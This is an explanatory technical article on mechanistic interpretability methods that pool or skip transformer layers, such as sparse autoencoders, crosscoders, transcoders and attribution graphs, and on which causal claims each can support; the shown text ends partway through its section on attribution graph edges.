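# Interpretability methods that pool or skip a model's layers, and the causal claims they can support

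## How layers, features and interventions work

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with behavioural testing, which looks only at a model's inputs and outputs. Most networks studied this way are transformers, the design behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer runs its layers in a fixed order, and a mechanistic explanation usually traces how results from one layer feed the next.

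Some interpretability methods do not follow a model's layers strictly in order. They describe the model with units that draw on many layers at once, or they attribute an effect on a late layer to an early one without describing what happens in between. The resulting descriptions are shorter and often easier to read, but whether they describe what causes the model's behaviour depends on how a transformer computes and on what an experiment inside one can establish.

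### The forward pass

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A forward pass is one run from text to scores. It starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector is the first state of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The paper compares the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all layers pass information to one another through it.

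Two kinds of layer take turns. An attention layer moves information between positions: at the word "it", for example, attention can bring in something that the stream holds at the noun "it" refers to. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one full step in two lines. With $x$ for the stream at one position and $l$ for the layer number, they amount to:

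$$x_{\text{mid}}^{l} = x^{l} + \text{Attn}^{l}(x^{l}, \text{ and the streams at earlier positions})$$

$$x^{l+1} = x_{\text{mid}}^{l} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_{\text{mid}}^{l})$$

Both lines add to the stream rather than overwriting it, so at layer 20 the stream is the token's starting vector plus the output of every attention and MLP layer so far. The model computes the logits by rescaling the last state of the stream and multiplying it by one more matrix.

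The equations also determine what can affect what. The MLP at layer 10 works on the sum of everything before it and receives nothing from layer 11. The order in which the model computes is its causal ordering, so a layer can affect later layers but never earlier ones. The mask inside attention also stops each position in the text from drawing on later positions. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) therefore treat the graph of a network's computation as its causal graph. Unlike an epidemiologist, who has to infer which variables could influence which, a researcher with access to a network knows every connection and parameter and can change any of them. The connections differ slightly between designs; Pythia models, for example, run the attention and MLP parts of each layer in parallel, so neither feeds the other within a layer.

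Because layers only add to the stream, whatever layer 3 writes stays there until a later layer cancels it, and layer 20 can read it directly. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of another to get "virtual weights", which connect any two layers. Layer 10 can also read layer 3's output, compute something new from it, and write a result that layer 20 reads. Layer 3 therefore reaches layer 20 by one direct route and many indirect ones, and knowing that it has an effect is not enough to tell which route carried it.

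### Features and superposition

To interpret the several thousand numbers in the stream, researchers now mostly look for directions, which are fixed combinations of those numbers. They prefer directions to single neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, because one neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. On this view, each concept corresponds to a direction, the state of the stream is approximately a weighted sum of such directions, and each weight shows how strongly its concept is present.

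A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. Superposition is the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using small networks that had to compress a list of features into a shorter vector and then recover the list. In one set-up, the list had 20 features and the vector had 5 dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept only the five most important. As the features became sparse, meaning that each was zero on most inputs, the network stored more of them along overlapping directions. Overlap causes interference, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in the features it overlaps with, but features that are rarely active together rarely interfere.

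*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest example of superposition, in which one dimension stores two features, one as +1 and the other as −1. If only one feature is active, the sign of the number identifies it, and applying a ReLU to the number and to its negative recovers both values. If both are active, they cancel, giving the same result as when neither is active. When each feature is independently active 1% of the time, this happens on one input in 10,000. A linear readout, however, explains only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are. A linear test can therefore give a poor score to a feature that the network stores and could recover.

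Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can come to respond to several unrelated things even in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, researchers can't read them off the neurons and have to estimate them. They usually do this by training a dictionary, a set of features for rewriting a model's activations (the internal values it computes on a given input) or its computations. In this work, a feature is a sparsely active unit, learned by the dictionary, that researchers hope represents one concept or one step of computation. This estimate may or may not match anything the network uses.

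The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the simplest such dictionary. It reads one layer's activations and reconstructs the same activations. An encoder turns the activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of feature values $z$, most of them zero. A decoder then adds up one direction per active feature, each scaled by its value, to give the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

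where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the sum of the feature values' sizes. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the rate of exchange between them. A large $\lambda$ gives a handful of active features that a person can inspect, at the price of losing part of the original vector. With a small $\lambda$ the reconstruction is accurate but needs so many features that it explains little. The penalty also has a side effect: it makes features come out weaker than they should even when they are clearly present. One variant, the top-k SAE, avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping the $k$ largest values.

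Researchers report the trade-off with two numbers, L0 and fidelity. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. To measure fidelity, they usually replace the original activations with the reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts the next token. Good scores are limited evidence that an SAE has learned good feature directions. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. The training objective also doesn't account for how later layers use $h$. An SAE reconstructs the network's state at one point, so researchers have to study separately how one state leads to the next. Transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input, and crosscoders, which cover several layers together, keep the sparse features but change what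 the dictionary has to reproduce.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers learn what a feature or component does by changing it and observing the result. Ablation removes its contribution by replacing its value with zero, its average, or its value on some other input, and the choice of replacement affects the result. McGrath and colleagues used values from other inputs, drawing on 15 alternative prompts for each ablation because the results varied considerably between replacements.

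In activation patching, a researcher replaces an internal activation with another value, usually one from an altered prompt, and observes the effect downstream. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the first prompt again, inserts a single activation from the second, and checks whether the answer moves towards "Rome". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) separates two directions of this test. Noising puts an activation from the altered prompt into the normal run and shows whether the original value was necessary. Denoising puts the normal activation into the altered run and shows whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. The two can give different results for the same component, and so can patching and ablation. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*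 (2026) proves that in some cases patching any one of several components flips a decision while ablating any one of them does not.

In steering, researchers add a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream and check whether the output shifts accordingly. They have used a single direction to make language models more or less likely to refuse requests. Barez and colleagues caution that such a direction may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

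Because of the causal ordering, making any of these edits at layer 10 leaves layers 1 to 9 as they were, and the model recomputes everything after layer 10.

### Direct and indirect effects

Consider three quantities in successive layers. Each unit of A adds 2 to B, each unit of B adds 3 to C, and each unit of A also adds 1 to C directly, through the residual stream:

$$B = 2A, \qquad C = 3B + A$$

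Removing one unit of A lowers B by 2, which lowers C by 6. The direct route from A to C lowers C by 1 more, so the total effect of A on C is 7. Removing the same unit while holding B at its old value lowers C by only 1, which is the direct effect. The other 6 is the indirect effect through B. In a real network, McGrath and colleagues define the total effect by letting a change spread freely through later layers, and the direct effect by resetting everything else to the value it had before the change.

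An ordinary ablation of A measures only its total effect on C, which is 7. The summary "each unit of A adds 7 to C" leaves out B but still correctly predicts the result of every change to A. It fails once someone intervenes on B. If A starts at 1, removing it while holding B fixed lowers C by 1, but the summary predicts a drop of 7. Removing B while leaving A at 1 lowers C by 6, but the summary predicts no change.

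Effects along different routes can also cancel. If each unit of B reduced C by half a unit, the indirect effect of A would be −1 and the direct effect +1, and removing A would leave C unchanged. Something close to this happened in the 7-billion-parameter language model that McGrath and colleagues studied. Late MLP layers partly undid what attention layers had written, so a small total effect did not show that a component was idle.

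The sum 6 + 1 = 7 comes out exactly because every step in the chain is a multiplication or an addition. The shares can fail to add up if C has a threshold and registers only the part of its input above 6. With A at 1, the input is 7 and C is 1. Removing B alone brings C to 0, and so does cutting only the direct route from A, so each seems to account for the whole effect. The shares add up to 2, but the effect is 1. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call this discrepancy an interaction effect in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They show that every component of a transformer is exposed to this effect because information can always flow around the component through the residual stream. They also show that the effect vanishes when the downstream computation is linear, up to a constant, over the range of the change. MLP and attention layers are not linear in general, so a claim about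 how much of an effect passed through B has to specify the state of the rest of the network at the time.

### Three strengths of claim

Researchers explaining a model make at least three kinds of claims about a feature. The weakest is that the feature is present. A stronger claim is that changing the feature changes the output. The strongest is that the feature affects the output through the intermediate steps given in the explanation.

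To show that a concept is present in a layer, researchers need only observe that the layer's activations predict the concept on new inputs better than some baseline does. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its running example. If a classifier can predict from one layer's activations whether the model is about to refuse a request, then refusal is decodable at that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes the refusal or that later layers use the information, because something in an earlier layer could be causing both the activations and the refusal.

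To show that changing a feature changes the output, researchers must intervene by ablating, patching or steering the feature and measuring what happens, ideally alongside other interventions for comparison. According to Joshi and colleagues, an intervention that alters refusal shows only that this change, at this layer, has that effect under the conditions tested. It would take further evidence to show that the feature is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the edit will work on new prompts written to get round the model's training.

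Testing a claim about intermediate steps requires intervening on those steps. For the chain above, that means changing A and checking that B moves by 2, then changing A with B held fixed and checking that the drop in C shrinks from 7 to 1, then changing B alone. Path patching is a similar intervention in a transformer. It replaces an activation along only one connection between two components and leaves it intact everywhere else. These interventions test mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation uses the same steps as the model, by checking whether both respond alike to changes. Shi and colleagues place mechanistic faithfulness at the top of a six-level scale and require the explanation to predict the results of changes it was not fitted to. They place functional substitution two levels lower. At that level, a reconstruction replaces the original activations and the model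 behaves as before. It ranks lower because a reconstruction can preserve behaviour while computing it differently.

A feature that pools several layers, or an arrow that runs straight from an early layer to a late one, may well correspond to a real concept, and removing it may change the output as the explanation predicts. "Each unit of A adds 7 to C" would pass both tests even though it omits B. Which of the three claims can a method support if it pools or skips layers?

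## Dictionaries that read and write across layers

The claims a pooled feature can support depend on which layers it reads from and which it reconstructs. A sparse autoencoder's features belong to a single layer, so a claim about one of them is a claim about that layer. Later dictionaries loosen this restriction in different ways.

### Why researchers pooled layers

Training a separate SAE on every layer produces many copies of the same feature, because what one layer writes usually persists in the residual stream and every later SAE has to learn it again. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary research note from Anthropic, gives a hypothetical example. Features 1 and 2 are present by layer $L$. The MLPs in layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them, say with a logical "and", into feature 3, and all three are still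 in the stream at layer $L+4$. SAEs on these five layers would find features 1 and 2 five times each and feature 3 three times, for a total of 13 features. In a causal graph of these features, most arrows would only connect a feature to its copy one layer later. An ideal dictionary covering all five layers would have 3 features, with arrows from 1 and 2 to 3.

Researchers shared dictionaries between layers before the crosscoder was introduced. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun and colleagues learned a single dictionary for the outputs of a transformer's different layers, hypothesizing that each output is a sparse sum of elementary directions common to all layers. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) similarly used one SAE trained on the residual stream at every layer. For a given token, individual features were often active at only one layer,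 and that layer could differ between tokens. This was contrary to the expectation that a feature would switch on at some layer and stay on afterwards.

Both dictionaries give a feature the same direction in every layer. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a crosscoder instead treats a feature as the same across layers if it is active on the same inputs, and lets its direction change. The difference matters if MLPs rotate a feature as they pass it along. Changing directions may not fully explain the single-layer activity, though, because the result in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* stayed much the same after a correction for differences between the layers' coordinates.

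Cross-layer superposition is another reason to pool layers, besides persistence. Suppose a model needs one step of computation to produce a feature and has more layers than steps. It can then split the step between the MLPs in layers 5 and 6, with each contributing part of the result. Layer 6 doesn't have to use layer 5's output, so both can work from what the residual stream already contained, almost like two halves of one wide layer. A dictionary trained on either MLP alone would capture only part of the feature.

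The same two layers could also form a multi-step circuit, in which layer 5 computes an intermediate result and layer 6 uses it. Merging the two layers' contributions into one feature is a fair description of cross-layer superposition, but it hides a step of a multi-step circuit. The two cases can look alike because each produces related activity in both layers.

### The acausal crosscoder

The basic crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues has a separate encoder matrix and decoder matrix for each layer but only one list of feature values. With $a^l$ for the activations at layer $l$, it computes

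$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\, a^{l} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{l} = W_{\text{dec}}^{l} f + b_{\text{dec}}^{l}$$

The encoder adds up contributions from every layer to get the feature values $f$. Each layer's decoder then turns the same values into a reconstruction $\hat{a}^{l}$ of that layer. Training minimises

$$\sum_{l} \|a^{l} - \hat{a}^{l}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i \sum_{l} \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{l}\|$$

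where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{l}$ is the direction that feature $i$ writes in layer $l$. The penalty charges a feature for its activity multiplied by the total length of its decoder vectors. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 in each of four layers therefore costs as much as four single-layer features. Joining the four vectors into one long vector and charging for its length would cost only $\sqrt{4} = 2$, which favours features that spread across layers. Lindsey and colleagues used the version without the discount, so that they could compare the loss directly with that of separate SAEs.

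Later work often changes how the crosscoder enforces sparsity. *fmxcoders* (2026), for instance, drops the penalty from its definition and keeps only the largest feature values, as a top-k SAE does. Researchers also train crosscoders on two models at once to find which features the models share.

This design is acausal because the encoder's sum includes layers later than the one being reconstructed. A feature that helps reconstruct layer 2 may take its value from layer 15, and the training data may not determine which layer it reads from.

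Suppose two layers have one activation each, and the two activations are equal and never negative on every training input. One feature with a decoder weight of 1 for each layer reconstructs both perfectly if its value equals theirs. An encoder with no bias produces that value whenever its two weights add up to 1. The weights (1, 0) read only the earlier layer, (0, 1) read only the later layer, and (0.5, 0.5) average the two. All these encoders produce the same feature values and reconstructions. Because the loss has no term for the encoder weights, it is the same for all of them, however much data of the same kind is added.

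Now a researcher runs the model on an input where both activations are 1 and patches the later one to 0. The earlier activation stays at 1 because the model has already computed it. The three encoders give 1, 0 and 0.5, so whether the feature counts as present depends on the encoder. Reconstruction error doesn't identify the right encoder. The true activations are (1, 0), and the reconstructions are (1, 1), (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), with squared errors of 1, 1 and 0.5. The encoder with the lowest error is therefore the one whose value matches neither layer. The researcher would learn even less by patching the earlier activation to 0. If the later layer copies the earlier one, both activations fall to 0 and all three encoders give 0.

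Suppose training happened to reach (0, 1). The feature's decoder would write to the earlier layer, and a diagram of the crosscoder would show an arrow to that layer. But the feature has no value until the model has computed the later layer, so it cannot cause anything in the earlier one. In a crosscoder, "writing to a layer" only means helping to reconstruct that layer's activations.

The decoder weights also give little indication of which layers a feature reads. According to *fmxcoders*, standard crosscoders spread each feature's decoder weights evenly over the layers, although on average only one or two layers effectively drive the feature's activity.

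An acausal feature can still be good evidence that related information is present in several layers, but claims about its effects are harder to test. To ablate it, a researcher has to run the whole model once to get the feature's value, subtract its direction at one or more layers, and run the rest again. The outcome depends on which layers the researcher edits, and the crosscoder's equations give no basis for choosing among them.

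### A guarantee from acausal features

Acausal features can still support a formal guarantee, as long as the guarantee is not about causes. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses them in a compact proof. Running a model on every example in a dataset proves exactly how well it performs on that dataset. A compact proof is meant to bound performance with less computation, by using some understanding of how the model works. Better understanding should allow a tighter bound for the same amount of computation.

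The proof goes through the layers in order. Let $f^l$ be the function that turns the activations at layer $l-1$ into those at layer $l$, and let $u$ be a single list of feature values, used at every layer. Suppose the crosscoder's reconstruction of layer $l-1$ is off by at most $\varepsilon^{l-1}$, and let $K^l$ be the largest factor by which layer $l$ can stretch the distance between two inputs. The error at layer $l$ is then at most

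$$\varepsilon^{l} = K^{l}\varepsilon^{l-1} + \big\|f^{l}(W_{\text{dec}}^{l-1}u) - W_{\text{dec}}^{l}u\big\|$$

The first term is the old error after the layer has stretched it. The second is new error: feed the reconstruction of layer $l-1$ into the model's real layer $l$, and measure how far the result lands from the crosscoder's reconstruction of layer $l$. After the last layer, $N$, the model's output lies within $\varepsilon^{N}$ of the crosscoder's reconstruction. If $y$ is the correct answer, the model's loss, measured here as a distance, satisfies

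$$\|a^{N} - y\| \le \varepsilon^{N} + \|W_{\text{dec}}^{N}u - y\|$$

The proof guarantees only a bound on the size of an error. It checks each step with the model's own function $f^l$ and takes $u$ as given, however the encoder computed it. The inequality would therefore still hold if the encoder computed $u$ entirely from the last layer. For the same reason, the inequality doesn't show that any feature in $u$ is a cause of the output.

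So far the bound is also too loose to be useful for a whole model, because errors grow quickly when each layer can amplify them. If every layer doubled the old error and added 0.1, a starting error of 0.1 would become 3.1 after four layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes its bound for a full model as vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out, but reports that the bound within a single MLP layer is not vacuous. The derivation starts from a simplified network with no interaction between token positions. Its treatment of attention is unfinished, and it does not yet cover normalisation in detail.

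The second term in the bound also needs an estimate that takes little compute, or the proof would be as much work as running the model. For an MLP, the paper gets one by treating each neuron as if one dominant feature drove it and then bounding the contributions of all the others. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the dominant feature made up only 30% of the total feature input to a neuron on average. Adding a training penalty on the other features raised this share to 80% but also raised reconstruction loss by 20%. With a milder penalty, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron of the second layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The sum of errors from the other features is also a useful measure of how much features interact, and the paper treats that measure as its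 main contribution.

### Reading from one layer

Lindsey and colleagues also tried crosscoders that respect the causal ordering. In their weakly causal crosscoder, each feature reads from a single layer $k$ and helps reconstruct layer $k$ and every later layer:

$$f^{k} = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{k}\, a^{k} + b_{\text{enc}}^{k}\big), \qquad \hat{a}^{l} = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l} f^{k} + b_{\text{dec}}^{l}$$

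The loss has the same form as before. Usage of "causal" varies a little. Barez and colleagues call a crosscoder causal if it reconstructs each layer using only that layer and earlier ones, even if a feature reads from several layers.

In the two-layer example, a feature that reconstructs both layers now has to read the earlier one, so (1, 0) is the only encoder left. When the researcher patches the later activation to 0, the feature stays at 1, so the later layer's reconstruction is wrong. This error shows that something other than the earlier layer has set the later activation.

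Restricting a dictionary to the causal order of the layers doesn't establish that an earlier layer affects a later one. Suppose both layers compute the same value separately from the token's starting vector. Their activations agree on every input, so a feature that reads the earlier layer can reconstruct the later one perfectly. If a researcher patches the earlier activation from 1 to 0, the feature and its reconstruction of the later layer fall to 0, but the real later activation stays at 1. The restriction rules out explanations in which an effect comes before its cause, but two layers may still agree because of a common cause.

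Weak causality allows a shortcut that Lindsey and colleagues call "hopping back". Suppose feature $j$ reads layer 1 and writes to all later layers, and feature $i$ reads layer 10. Using ablation or gradients, a researcher finds that $i$ is active mainly because of what $j$ writes to layer 10. With a separate SAE on each layer, the researcher would have to trace that contribution through a copy of the feature in layer 9, another in layer 8, and so on. The crosscoder computes $j$ from layer 1, so the researcher can immediately attribute the contribution to layer 1. A circuit traced this way may have far fewer steps than the model has layers.

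The hop is harmless if layers 2 to 9 only carried the feature along. If layer 5 read it, computed something from it and wrote the result back, the hop wrongly attributes layer 5's computation to layer 1. This is the same mistake as summarising the chain from A through B to C as "each unit of A adds 7 to C". The training loss cannot distinguish the two cases, because it only measures how well the decoder matches layer 10's activations. The note warns that, with hopping back, "the causal description it provides likely differs from that of the underlying model". Lindsey and colleagues had found causal crosscoders helpful for simplifying graphs of how features interact, but left open how to validate the results.

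They also discuss whether a description can be exact and still be the wrong one. Each step from neurons to SAE features to crosscoder features takes the description further from the model's literal parts. A researcher can add the reconstruction errors back as extra terms so that the description matches the model's activations exactly at every layer. But a perfect match on the inputs the researcher ran doesn't establish what would happen after an intervention. They think it plausible that the simpler description would justify this drawback.

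### From representation to computation

SAEs and crosscoders describe what the activations contain. For studying circuits, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, consider SAEs suboptimal because they decompose representations rather than computations. A per-layer transcoder models a computation instead. It takes the input $x$ of one MLP and predicts that MLP's output. Dunefsky and colleagues define it by

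$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and train it to minimise

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

A transcoder uses the same equations as an SAE, except that the target is the MLP's output instead of $x$. The transcoder is itself an MLP, but has many more units, few of which are active at a time.

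Dunefsky and colleagues wanted to describe connections between features that hold for every input. Patching on one prompt might show that an SAE feature for Polish surnames before an MLP activates some feature after it. But on another prompt, a feature for English surnames might have the same effect, or the Polish feature might be active and have no effect, because the MLP's response depends on its whole input. With transcoders, the direct connection between two features at the same token is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. This number doesn't change after training, and the prompt only determines how active the earlier feature is. Researchers can apply the same method to the vectors for individual tokens to learn about a feature without running the model on any text. For one feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the tokens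 with the strongest direct effect included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski".

A crosscoder can also cover the two sides of an MLP. Lindsey and colleagues trained one whose encoders read only the stream before an MLP and whose decoders reconstructed both that stream and the MLP's output. Its features fell into clear groups that wrote only to the stream before the MLP, only to the output, or to both. The output-only features looked like ones the MLP had newly computed. One of them was active on words expressing uniqueness, and its inputs were features for particular words such as "special" and "exceptional".

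A transcoder with few active features has trouble imitating an MLP, for a mathematical reason. An MLP built with ReLUs acts as a linear map as long as the same neurons stay on, and that map can move the output in a large number of independent directions. A transcoder with 32 active features can move its output in at most 32. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore proposed the skip transcoder, which has an additional linear path from input to output:

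$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

On Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, replacing an MLP with a skip transcoder raised the model's loss by 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for an SAE trained on the MLP's output. The skip transcoder's features also scored higher (84.6% against 80.5%) on an automated test of how well a written description predicts where a feature is active. Much of the gain in fidelity comes from the linear path. On the smaller model Pythia-160M, with 32 active features, a plain transcoder raised the loss by 1.23%, an SAE by 1.10%, and a skip transcoder by 0.73%. But the linear path acts on every input and does not consist of sparse features, so part of the computation now lies outside the features that a person can inspect. Paulo and colleagues left the interpretation of that part to future work.

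The cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, gives a transcoder's features the reach of a crosscoder's. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^{\ell}$ for the stream that a layer's features read and $y^{\ell}$ for that layer's MLP output, Ameisen and colleagues write

$$z^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}$$

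JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. The loss is

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, z_i^{\ell}\big)$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ into one long vector, and the constant $c$ controls how quickly the penalty rises. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature costs little more than a moderately active one.

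The design is strictly causal because every feature reads the stream before the model computes any of the outputs that the feature helps predict. It needs many more parameters than per-layer transcoders. For the 18-layer research model, which has MLPs in 17 layers, a CLT has 153 blocks of decoder weights, while per-layer transcoders would have 17. A CLT also leaves out attention. Lindsey and colleagues had suggested several ways to deal with that, such as holding the attention pattern fixed for each prompt or training an interpretable replacement for attention layers.

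The table sets the designs side by side. "Writes" means reconstructing or predicting a value.

| Design | Each feature reads | Each feature writes | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | One layer's activations | The same activations | Representation |
| Acausal crosscoder | All covered layers, later ones included | All covered layers | Representation |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | One layer | That layer and later covered layers | Representation |
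| Per-layer transcoder | The input of one MLP | The same MLP's output | Computation |
| Skip transcoder | The input of one MLP | The same MLP's output, alongside a linear path | Computation |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The stream at one layer | The MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones | Computation |

A CLT is strictly causal and models computation, but it can still misrepresent the model's steps. Its features may predict the output of layer 10's MLP directly from the residual stream at layer 1, whereas the real MLP reads the residual stream at layer 10.

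Ameisen and colleagues show the consequences with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Per-layer transcoders gave a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT collapsed them all into features at layer 1, much as the ideal crosscoder reduces 13 features to 3. This makes the graph easier to read and more robust, since tracing a path back through per-layer transcoders fails if any one layer's dictionary lacks its copy of the feature. But in the per-layer graph, some Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, which started a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another. The CLT's graph doesn't show this interaction. They write that if the interaction also happens in the model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful on this point. Per-layer transcoders are approximations too, so their graph doesn't prove that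 the interaction happens in the model.

### Gemma Scope 2

Most researchers depend on dictionaries that others have trained and released. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest public collections, trained on Google's Gemma 3 models. It covers five model sizes, with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. Every size has SAEs for all layers, and transcoders for all layers both with and without a skip path. Every size also has weakly causal crosscoders, but these cover only four layers, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. The CLTs cover all layers but exist only for the two smallest models. One obstacle to training them on larger models is that the number of parameters in a multi-layer dictionary grows with the square of the number of layers.

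McDougall and colleagues chose weak causality so that features cannot use information from later layers to encode earlier ones. Their initialization also favors earlier layers. They built the initial multi-layer dictionaries from features of trained single-layer ones, starting with the earliest layer, and each time they picked a feature, they removed its closest matches in later layers. A persistent concept therefore tends to enter training as a feature of the earliest layer where the procedure picks it up. In the crosscoder they tracked, the decoder weights stayed fairly similar to their initial values throughout training. The layer that such a feature reads may therefore partly reflect the initialization, which makes it weak evidence of where the model first computes the concept.

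The model card for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* recommends the single-layer SAEs and transcoders at the four chosen depths for most work, generally with 64,000 or 256,000 features and 30 to 60 active per token. The exception is full circuit analysis, which needs a dictionary at every layer. For attribution graphs, the card recommends the skip transcoders trained on all layers. The release has no CLTs as an alternative for the three larger models.

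The crosscoders skip many layers. In the 27-billion-parameter model, they cover layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. A feature that reads layer 16 and reconstructs layer 31 skips 14 layers whose activations the crosscoder never received in training. It can show that information at layer 16 predicts something at layer 31, but a researcher has to examine the layers in between to learn how one leads to the other.

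## How attribution graphs are computed and what they leave out

An attribution graph shows how the features active on a single prompt contribute to one another and to the output. An explanation needs this as well as the list of active features that a dictionary provides. Ameisen and colleagues built their graphs on cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), and several other groups have reimplemented the method. In the original model, contributions from different features don't simply add up, so the method computes the graph on a substitute model in which they do.

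### The replacement model and its local version

An attribution graph starts from a replacement model, in which the CLT's predictions replace every MLP output while the attention layers run as usual. The predictions are imperfect, so later layers receive a slightly wrong residual stream, unlike those the CLT was trained on, and the errors build up. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on prompts that the original 18-layer research model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With the largest CLT, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of these prompts.

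That is too unreliable for explaining a particular output, so for each prompt they study, they run the original model once, record its internal values, and use those values to build a local replacement model. The local model differs from the original in three ways.

CLT features still replace the MLPs, but the researchers now add an error term at every layer and token position. This term is a constant equal to the true MLP output minus the CLT's prediction.

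The local replacement model also freezes attention patterns. An attention head's QK (query-key) circuit compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position the head can attend to, and converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1. These weights are the attention pattern. The head's OV (output-value) circuit takes a linearly transformed copy of the stream at each position, multiplies it by that position's weight, and adds the results to the current position. Once the weights are fixed at their recorded values, only the OV circuit is left, and it only multiplies by constants and adds.

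Finally, most transformers rescale the stream before it enters a layer, dividing it by a number that depends on its size. The local replacement model fixes that number at its recorded value. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts circuit tracing to image diffusion models, makes the same three substitutions and notes that none of them changes the output on the chosen input.

Parts of this method come from earlier work. Elhage and colleagues separated the QK and OV circuits to study attention-only models. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, used SAEs and transcoders to make a model's OV and MLP computations strictly linear. Ameisen and colleagues added cross-layer features and the error terms.

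The exact match between the local replacement model and the original comes from those error terms, so it is not evidence that the two work the same way. Suppose an MLP computes $x^2$ from a single number and a transcoder has learned to predict $2x$. On a prompt where $x$ is 3, the MLP gives 9, the transcoder gives 6, and the error term is 3. The local replacement model computes $2x + 3$, which also gives 9. A useless transcoder that always predicts 0 would have an error term of 9, and its local replacement model would match just as well. If $x$ changes to 4 with the error terms held fixed, the MLP gives 16, the first replacement model gives 11, and the second still gives 9.

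Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and becomes less accurate further away. The comparison is a little generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation also has the function's slope at that point, and matching the original model's output on one prompt doesn't guarantee that. For example, $2x + 3$ equals $x^2$ at $x = 3$, but its slope there is 2 instead of 6, so it gets even very small changes wrong. Ameisen and colleagues test separately whether the two models share a mechanism, by perturbing both.

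### Edges between features

With attention and normalisation frozen, the only nonlinear steps left are the thresholds that determine whether each feature is active. Everything between one feature and the next is linear, so contributions can be summed.

The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. There is one error node for each layer and token position. The open-source library described in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) includes output tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

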